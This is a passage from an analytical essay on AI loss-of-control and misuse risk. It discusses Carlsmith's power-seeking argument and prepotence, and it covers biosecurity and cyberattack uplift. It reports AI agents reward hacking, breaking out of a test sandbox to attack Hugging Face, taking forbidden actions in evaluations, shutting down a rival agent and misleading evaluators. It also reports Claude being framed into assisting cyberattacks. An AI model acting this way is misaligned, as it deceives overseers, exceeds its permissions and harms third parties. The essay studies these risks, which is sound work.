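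In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replied that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but doubts that it would often change it. Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is its present one, so it will choose whichever leads to more paperclips, which is nearly always to keep making them.

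Häggström allows that a machine might sometimes give up its goal. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten a machine built to maximize paperclips, saying it will destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximizer changes its goal, and promise a mountain of paperclips if it does. The paperclip maximizer would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips, so even this counts as instrumental reasoning.

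He also thinks that Müller and Cannon confuse understanding a moral claim with accepting it. A superintelligent Go player could understand that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments and still not care, just as people can know a religion's rules without following them.

Häggström admits that his reply could fail if three disputed philosophical claims are all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that an agent who knows them must act on them. He is sceptical but gives the combination some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. Even if all three are true, people would be safe only if keeping them alive were objectively right.

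Häggström's argument is stronger than Müller and Cannon's. Müller and Cannon show that a very intelligent machine could probably think about whether its goals are good, but their conclusion requires that such thinking would reliably make it harmless. Many intelligent people understand the moral case against what they are doing and do it anyway. But Häggström's reply assumes that the machine has a stable final goal, and he concedes that this makes part of his reasoning circular. Present AI systems behave differently in different contexts and don't obviously have such a goal.

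In his reply, he discusses the *kind* of intelligence that loss of control requires but says little about the amount. The paperclip machine is superintelligent by assumption, so nobody can infer from it that a much weaker system would be dangerous. Müller and Cannon rejected the standard argument about superintelligence, but they still thought that highly capable instrumental AI, which is less intelligent, could do significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and that this was perhaps a catastrophic risk.

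### Carlsmith's three properties

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the funder Open Philanthropy, gives a more exact account of what a dangerous system would need. Carlsmith concentrates on systems that seek power because other accidents are easier to contain. A melted reactor does terrible damage, but it doesn't resist being cleaned up. He names three properties that would make an AI system's power-seeking worth taking seriously. AlphaGo, for comparison, has only one of them.

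| Property | What it means | Does AlphaGo have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion | No, because skill at Go brings very little power |
| Agentic planning | It makes and carries out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world | Yes, within the game |
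| Strategic awareness | The model it plans with represents, reasonably accurately, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world | No, because its model covers only the board |

Carlsmith writes that a system could meet the capability condition without being human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence. It only has to beat the best humans at *some* set of tasks that confer power.

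The system Carlsmith describes must still be capable enough to almost fully automate the tasks in question. To count as strategically aware, it must be able to answer, about as well as humans can, questions such as what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and use the same understanding in its plans. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar low enough to include some systems that may not be very threatening, so the three properties are closer to a minimum for this kind of danger than to a guarantee of it.

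Today's leading AI agents have these properties to some extent. They plan over many steps and can explain quite well what would happen if someone shut them down. It is harder to tell how much they use that knowledge when they plan. They also still depend on people for much of the work needed to gain power.

### What a later date does to the risk

Carlsmith built an argument for existential catastrophe by 2070 from six premises. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

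| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
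| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 per cent. Now suppose that a sceptic thinks Carlsmith was far too optimistic about technical progress, and puts the chance that such systems become possible by 2070 at 20 per cent instead of 65. If the sceptic accepts all his other figures, the result is

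0.20 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.016,

or about 1.6 per cent. That is less than a third of the original estimate, but still about one chance in 63. And if the systems do become possible, the risk is the product of the other five probabilities:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079,

or about 8 per cent, whichever figure anyone puts in the first row. A later date postpones this 8 per cent without reducing it. Someone who is sure that the systems will arrive, but only in 2100, should worry less about 2070 and just as much about the century after it.

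Keeping the other five figures fixed is a simplification. If the systems arrive late, researchers will have had more time to learn how to control them, which could make the third premise less likely. Systems that arrive in 2068 would also leave only two years for things to go wrong before Carlsmith's deadline, and his total would not include later disasters.

The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project gave an estimate of 0.12 per cent. Doubts about when the systems will arrive could hardly explain a figure that low. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's other figures would reach it only by giving the systems about a 1.5 per cent chance of arriving, and the sceptics expected powerful AI this century. They must therefore have doubted one or more of the later premises.

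Carlsmith's estimates are also least certain for the later premises. A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but it falls far short of ending human power. He expected people to respond to smaller failures first, by recalling products, passing laws or banning some systems, and he thought these responses might well be enough. His low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He also noted that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

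In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. He had probably become more worried about what the systems would do, since expecting them sooner could hardly explain the rise by itself. Even if he had become certain that they would be possible by 2070, his original figures would have given only about 8 per cent, plus the percentage point or two he allowed for disasters that don't fit his premises.

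### Unstoppable without being a superior mind

Carlsmith's argument requires a machine that plans. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, tried to describe the danger without assuming even that. They call an AI system "prepotent" if putting it into use would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- The change is at least as great as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
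- Humans cannot stop or reverse it, even if every one of them agrees that they should.

The definition of prepotence concerns a system's effects, so it doesn't require any particular level of intelligence. Critch and Krueger use "system" to mean any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate. Many simple programs could therefore be prepotent together even if none of them was dangerous alone. Critch and Krueger avoid starting from superintelligence because they think an AI could threaten humanity without having every ability that the term implies. They suggest three abilities that might each be enough.

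One is technological autonomy, which means doing independent research and engineering better than the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals. This is a poor example of danger from limited AI, because a system that could do this would be well beyond human level in most of the ways that matter, even if it was very bad at other things, such as writing poetry.

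Another is social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger point out that Hitler's speeches and writings, at a time of political turmoil, did a great deal to bring about the Holocaust. The example shows how much harm persuasion can do, but Hitler also had a party, a police force and an army, and he was not prepotent, since other countries eventually stopped him. Persuading several governments to surrender power, and to keep surrendering it once they noticed what was happening, would probably take a broad understanding of politics, economics and human psychology.

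The remaining ability is replication speed, and the case that limited AI could be enough is much stronger here. A system might copy itself and consume the Earth's resources too quickly for people to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare such a system to a virus that kills a large animal. The virus is not more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. It only has to solve the narrow problem of getting past the immune system, and the animal dies as a side effect of its replication.

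The comparison shows that something need not be more intelligent than a mind to defeat it. But humanity has defences that an animal's body lacks. People can study a new virus, quarantine the sick and design a vaccine, and they wiped out smallpox this way. A machine that copied itself would also need materials and energy, and at present the factories that could supply it with chips depend on human workers. Software can copy itself much faster, but only onto computers that people own and can disconnect. A replicator without broader abilities would have to spread too fast or too quietly for people to use their intelligence against it.

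Critch and Krueger did not think any AI system of 2020 posed an existential risk. They give three answers to the question of which abilities would be enough under their definition, and at least one looks very different from a human-level mind.

### General in all but name

A sceptic could reply that any system able to overpower humanity would effectively have general intelligence. Müller and Cannon's point about frames supports this, and so does the fact that people adapt. If a system was brilliant at hacking and bad at everything else, governments could disconnect networks, fall back on paper records and send technicians to cut the power to data centres. Because people could exploit each weakness, a system would need to be good at many things to win a long struggle against determined opponents.

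This is convincing for a deliberate takeover against determined resistance. But a system can be good at many things and still be far from matching people across most cognitive tasks. To take over, it would not need to be able to teach a class, design a kitchen or comfort a grieving friend. It could also get people to make up for some of its weaknesses. Carlsmith lists payment, persuasion and threats among the ways it might obtain human labour, so an AI that could not repair a generator might hire an electrician.

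Human-level ability isn't sufficient either. Billions of people have human-level intelligence, and none of them has ever overpowered all the others. A human-level AI would be more dangerous than a human mainly because it might run as thousands of fast copies that coordinate better than people do. A less capable system could also be fast and run as many copies. Human level is therefore an arbitrary threshold for a takeover, because a system might need much more than human ability in hacking or strategy and much less in most other things.

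The objection also depends on people resisting. They might not notice the problem, a company might be reluctant to switch off a very profitable system, or people could lose influence gradually without a struggle. Loss of control also doesn't have to involve a takeover. A program that kept copying itself between badly protected servers might fit the European Union's definition, because nobody could reliably shut it down, even if it were much less capable than a human. Such a program could do serious damage without being able to defeat everyone, though whether it could cause extinction is a separate question.

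If the sceptic calls every system with the abilities needed to take over "general", the claim that only general AI can take over becomes true almost by definition. The sceptic then has to show that AI with those abilities is far off. That is harder than showing that AI won't soon match people at most tasks, because general-purpose models already have much of the breadth a takeover would require.

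### Misbehaviour in current systems

None of this would be urgent if machines started to act against their users' wishes only once they were as intelligent as people. In fact, they already do so. On 1 December 2026 the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how AI agents behave, which covers 17 tests. One of them measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a high score without really doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the results for 25 scenarios:

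| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

One of the most capable models available cheated least, so cheating does not simply increase with intelligence. The large differences between companies' models suggest that training matters a great deal. These rates come from test scenarios, and agents may cheat much less often in ordinary use.

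Cheating on a test is also very different from seeking power, because a model can take a shortcut without any plan to gain influence or avoid being switched off. But the two may be connected. The technology news site ITHome reports that, according to research Anthropic published in August, models that learn to cheat in training go on to misbehave in more serious ways.

According to the same site, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July because they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. They broke out of the controlled environment to do so. In Müller and Cannon's terms, the agents widened their frame by treating the boundary of the test as one more obstacle. No version of these systems could do most of the work that people do. The ability to look beyond the given problem, which Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence, therefore evidently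 comes in degrees and can appear well before human level.

Intelligence need not bring moral restraint. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has measured how often models break the rules of its evaluations without being prompted to cheat. It uses another AI model to review each system's reasoning and actions, and treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in hacking exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Häggström would expect roughly this, since the models could represent the objection without acting on it. But it is only weak evidence about superintelligence, because the rules of a hacking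 exercise are not deep moral truths, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produces its behaviour.

Anthropic has seen something closer to power-seeking in experiments it designed to bring out dangerous tendencies. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent when several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations. In other tests, it gave evaluators a misleading impression of the quality of its work. Removing a competitor to succeed at a task is a very small-scale example of instrumental convergence, although the experimenters had set up the competition.

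### Why capability still matters

Although misbehaviour is this common, no AI system has yet escaped human control for good. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection drawn partly from the organisation's own tests, suggests that agents still lack the ability. In 25 of the incidents, an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But in none did an agent effectively disable the software monitoring it or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. Some incidents came close in severity to the actions needed to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", a copy of the agent running outside its developer's control. Keeping such a copy running despite a serious effort to shut it down appeared to be well beyond the agents' abilities.

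METR staff reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's models. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models, as of July, was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well, and thought its report fell far short of what would be needed to confidently rule out misalignment. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

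The sceptics have some support. LeCun says that present AI is not smart enough to take over, and the best guess of people who test AI systems professionally is that he is right about present systems. Anyone who argues that intelligence has nothing to do with loss of control has to explain why limited capability is the main thing keeping the risk low.

The risk of losing control is low because AI lacks some quite specific abilities. An agent would have to avoid or disable monitoring, cover its tracks, and survive while skilled people tried to shut it down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly begins its argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model could become good at these things while remaining poor at architecture, animation or office work, so a forecast of when AI will match people at most tasks does not predict when AI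 will gain these abilities. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, because better models may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect.

The protection that comes from models being weak may also end quickly. METR used much more of Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. If AI is speeding up that research, developers will have less time to replace this protection with safeguards that work on strong models. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own assessment is that the relevant abilities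 and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case tests of one model would give little warning about the next.

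## Specialised capabilities in biology and cyberattack

An AI would have to do almost everything itself to take power from people, but to help someone cause a disaster it only has to supply what that person lacks. The person already has the aim, and may also have money, patience and years of training. If they lack only one skill, an AI with that skill and no others could be enough.

Transformer predicts that the first society-wide harms from AI will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else, and compares them to a toddler with a gun. The comparison shows that something can be deadly without being clever. But a gun is a finished weapon that almost anyone can use, whereas the design of a molecule is only a plan that someone still has to carry out, and a lot can go wrong in the process.

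### From intention to disaster

An attack has to get through roughly six steps before it does great harm, and AI affects them differently.

| Step | What has to happen | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Somebody wants to cause mass harm | Very little directly, though people who thought the task hopeless may now try |
| Knowledge | The attacker learns what is possible and how | It can explain expert material and answer questions |
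| Design | The attacker chooses or devises a harmful agent, or a way into a computer system | It can propose molecules and genomes, or find flaws in software |
| Execution | The attacker makes the agent, or carries out the break-in | It can mostly only advise in a laboratory, but can do much of a break-in itself |
| Spread | The harm reaches many people or machines | It can repeat a cyberattack against many targets at once |
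| Failed defence | Nobody stops the attack or limits the damage | It can help attackers to hide and defenders to find them |

Multiplying the chances of getting through each step gives the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of gaining the knowledge, 80 per cent of finding a design that could work, 5 per cent of making it, 20 per cent of getting it to spread and 50 per cent of getting past the defences. The result is

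0.50 × 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.002,

or one in 500. An AI that made the knowledge and the design certain would raise this only to one in 200. An AI that raised the chance of making the agent from 5 to 50 per cent would raise it to one in 50, because that step was the main obstacle. A tool can therefore be brilliant at design and add little danger. The number of attempts matters too. If AI led ten times as many people to try, a disaster would become about ten times as likely, even if each attempt were as hopeless as before.

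How much help an attacker needs also depends on their expertise. An experienced virologist could get through most of the steps unaided and might lack only one skill. A novice would need help with nearly all of them, and so would need something more like a patient tutor in several subjects than a specialised tool. The single-skill argument is therefore strongest for experts, who are far fewer than novices.

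### Toxic molecules and new viruses

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, uses software called MegaSyn to invent molecules that might become medicines. Its scientists normally use toxicity data to avoid dangerous side effects. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company for a talk on how people could misuse such software. Company scientist Fabio Urbina and chief executive Sean Ekins then had MegaSyn look for toxic molecules similar to the nerve agent VX. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidates, many of which it predicted would be more toxic than VX.

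Urbina and colleagues published the result in 2022, and it became the standard example of how easily a helpful narrow system can become a harmful one. They made none of the molecules. Sciencebase's *Whoops! AI might have invented 40000 new toxic nerve agents…but probably not* points out that the predictions may be wrong and that none of the compounds may be toxic. von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. If attackers never lacked designs for poisons, 40,000 more hardly help them.

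Viruses are harder to design and more worrying, because they copy themselves. In March 2025, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that AI tools could design fairly simple things such as toxins, but that none could design a wholly new virus, partly because the data to train such a tool did not exist.

Six months later, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, announced that AI had written complete genomes for working bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) is the peer-reviewed account. The team used the DNA model Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1. Their template was ΦX174, an 11-gene phage that biologists have studied for decades, and its host was a harmless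 strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. The models generated thousands of candidate genomes. The team filtered these with other software and built nearly 300, of which 16 worked, or about one in 19.

One of the sixteen AI-designed phages multiplied faster than ΦX174 when the two competed for the same bacteria. The team also bred two strains of bacteria that ΦX174 could no longer infect. A mixture that included all sixteen phages overcame one strain after a single transfer to a fresh culture and the other after two, while a comparable mixture of natural phages had still failed after five. This could be valuable in medicine, since drug-resistant infections kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States, according to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*.

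People disagree about how much of this the AI invented. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), by a pseudonymous blogger with an academic background in phages, compares the work to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then giving it the poem's opening line. If the model produces something about a sailor and an albatross, it has learned that poem, but this doesn't show that it can write poetry. A reviewer on PREreview praised the experiments but complained that an early version of the paper had no explicit baselines, which made it hard to tell how much the model had contributed. On the other hand, one of the working genomes is only about 93 per cent similar to the closest known natural genome, and some guidelines treat anything below 95 per cent as a new species of phage.

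The critics are probably right that this was a variation on a known virus, which leaves the National Academies' conclusion about wholly new viruses more or less intact. That is only partly reassuring, because an attacker would not need a new virus. *From prompts to genomes*, a paper on this kind of design, gives a better reason for calm by arguing that the difficulty has moved from writing plausible DNA to writing DNA that works, since a virus also has to copy itself, package its genome and suit its host. ΦX174 is about as small and well understood as a virus can be, and most of the designs for it still failed.

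The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect people, animals or plants from its training data. King and colleagues report that, as a result, the model could not design such viruses in earlier tests. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, called this safeguard commendable but warned that further training could partly undo it. They said it was unclear how easy this would be or how well it would work.

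### Screening orders for DNA

Turning a design into a physical protein or virus usually involves a company that makes DNA to order. Most such companies use software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, describes a Microsoft-led test of this defence. The team used freely available protein-design tools to generate about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. The screening software caught nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Eric Horvitz, who led the project, describes the variants as "paraphrased" in Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

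The team then spent ten months quietly working with screening companies on a patch, which DNA suppliers around the world received before the study appeared in October 2025. The patched software missed about 3 per cent of the variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Nobody had made any of the proteins, so it was not known whether the variants would still be harmful.

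*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, a later paper by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, bears on this doubt. It tested the design tools in a laboratory using harmless proteins. The results suggest that the tools may not be able to alter a protein enough to evade patched software while keeping the protein functional. In July 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, by Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, gave four patched screening programs harder tests. Two did well without any changes, and newer versions of the other two improved.

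Researchers found the weakness before any known attacker did, and the defence currently works against widely used tools. It may not last, because the software flags sequences that resemble known threats. Wittmann and colleagues warn that it will fail if AI learns to design working proteins that resemble none of them. Programs that predict what a sequence does are not ready for use.

James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. In terms of the six steps, the danger stays low because few people have the intent, and a narrow design tool doesn't change how many do.

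### Do chatbots help novices?

General-purpose language models might affect far more people than design tools do, because anyone can ask them questions. The risk they add depends on their uplift, which is how much they improve a person's ability to do something harmful compared with the other tools available. For example, a chatbot provides no uplift if it repeats what a search engine would have found.

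*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants worked on eight sets of difficult computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and worked alternately with and without models. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, could program, and worked under only one condition. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed, and nearly 90 per cent reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

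The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a test of virology troubleshooting, experts scored an average of 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models by themselves 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices apparently failed to make full use of the models' greater knowledge.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without a teacher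 on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
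| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no significant difference to the main result. The gap between the two groups in growing cells narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Participants with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, but both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and people who used the models more did not do better.

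This null result is weak. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against an enormous effect but not against a moderate one.

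The study made the work easier for novices than a real attack would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous process. But the models date from the middle of 2025, so newer ones may give more help, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

The non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND later reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then assemble them. Of the people with models, 56 had asked for the right materials, but *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that many of them had also asked for wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 had started the lab work with a plan that could have worked,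 and 12 of them (41 per cent) finished the task. The original count had compared those 12 with all 56, which made manual work seem to be the obstacle.

Bad advice from the models was thus part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The null result is therefore much weaker evidence about current models, but this doesn't show that they would help. The 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so better advice might not have brought everyone else up to 41 per cent, and the cloning task was only one of three that participants had to finish. Somebody would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out whether they help.

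### Skill, materials and access to a laboratory

Many biologists think the need for practical skill is the public's main protection against biological attacks. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent takes much more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. When a delicate experiment fails, someone has to work out why, and nobody learns to do that from a textbook alone. Scholars call such know-how "tacit knowledge" because people who have it find it hard to write down.

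In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, a reply written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that "tacit knowledge" groups together very different skills. Handling basic equipment takes days to learn with a teacher and weeks without one. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people have. About 7,500 students, including some still at school, compete each year in iGEM, a contest to engineer living things.

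The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells in eight weeks with no teacher, which fits SecureBio's view that basic skills come quickly. But only about one in 17 participants overall completed all three core tasks, even with the right materials provided, so a series of moderately easy steps can still be hard to finish. The students in iGEM also have teammates and experienced mentors, which a lone attacker would not.

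The virology scores suggest that AI can often explain why a known procedure went wrong, but it is worse at deciding what to do next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested this second skill in *LabBench*, a test from the start-up Gamow Labs. They gave five leading agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked each agent for the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that earlier tests often use images and charts that scientists selected for publication, while daily laboratory work is full of failed experiments and conflicting observations. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes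 a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it at the bench.

Robots might one day do the manual work. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six months the model designed more than 36,000 experiments on making a common fluorescent protein, the machines ran them, and the cost fell from a previous best of $698 a gram to $422. People chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients along the way, so the saving was not due to the model alone. An attacker using such a laboratory would not need manual skill, but the company that owns it can see what its customers order and refuse to make it.

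Controls on materials and equipment may therefore be a more reliable defence than the difficulty of the work, because better chatbots do not directly weaken them. Governments are trying to strengthen these controls. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a headline summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The same article cites RAND's view that governments need several layers of safeguards because no single one can stop someone from using AI to try to develop a weapon. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* groups the available measures by whether they apply to the protein's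 design, the DNA order or the design software.

The practical-skill objection is right about novices at present, but it hardly applies to the expert in Transformer's example, who already has the skill and a laboratory. A good design tool could supply the one thing that expert lacks. Nobody can run a trial on malicious experts, so the evidence about them is mostly what the tools can do for honest ones. King's team had expert phage biologists, a purpose-built method and a harmless virus, and still had to build nearly 300 genomes to get 16 that worked.

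### AI that carries out cyberattacks

A cyberattack needs no laboratory, and an AI agent can carry it out itself. The result of each attempt is also clear at once, while a biologist may wait days to see whether an experiment has worked. As these differences would suggest, AI has played a part in real cyberattacks well before any known biological attack.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demand money from them. In November 2025 the company described a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. It got Claude to help by presenting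 the attacks as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for only a handful of important decisions in each attack.

Claude made requests far faster than human hackers could, but it exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some outside researchers complained that the company had published too little technical evidence to check its account. Anthropic also has mixed motives, since reports that its model is dangerously capable embarrass the company but also make its technology look impressive.

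The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 went further in one respect, because no human directed it. But the agents belonged to OpenAI, so the incident is evidence of what such agents can do, not of how criminals have used them. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of a break-in more effective and attacks more frequent and intense, but that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The Hugging Face attack suggests that this last forecast was too slow.

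AI also helps defenders. At the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. They found 54 of these and repaired 43, and they also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Software owners have an advantage because they can search their own code before releasing it. But a repair protects only the computers that receive it, and hospitals and small firms often run old software for years. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

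These attacks involved theft, extortion and spying, and none came close to a catastrophe. To kill many people, a cyberattack would have to disable something like a power grid and keep it disabled while engineers tried to restore it. Cyberattacks are therefore the clearest evidence that AI can carry out harmful work, but weak evidence about catastrophic harm. A successful biological attack could be catastrophic, but nobody has shown that AI has helped anyone come near to carrying one out.

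### How narrow are the dangerous systems?

People often cite all these cases as proof that narrow AI is dangerous, but several of the systems involved are not narrow.

| System | Breadth | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| MegaSyn | Narrow | Designs for molecules that might be toxic |
| Protein-design tools in the screening study | Narrow | Altered versions of harmful proteins |
| Evo 1 and Evo 2 | One domain, but many uses within it | Genomes for phages |
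| Chatbots in the two novice studies | General-purpose | Advice and answers |
| Claude in the 2025 cyberattacks | General-purpose | Most of the work of the attacks |

The narrow systems contributed only designs. The systems that taught novices or broke into networks were general-purpose models with jagged capabilities. The six steps make this unsurprising, because a tool that helps with only one step needs a user who can do the rest. There is therefore rather little evidence that strictly narrow AI is dangerous, and it mainly concerns what experts could do with better designs.

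The distinction between general and specialised models is also becoming less clear. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, work that scientists usually give to specialised models. Laboratory tests found evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to all five chosen targets. About 11 per cent of the designs succeeded, according to UA.News. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the general model was partly relying on narrow tools. The same combination might help an attacker, because a chatbot that can operate a difficult design program reduces the expertise its user needs.

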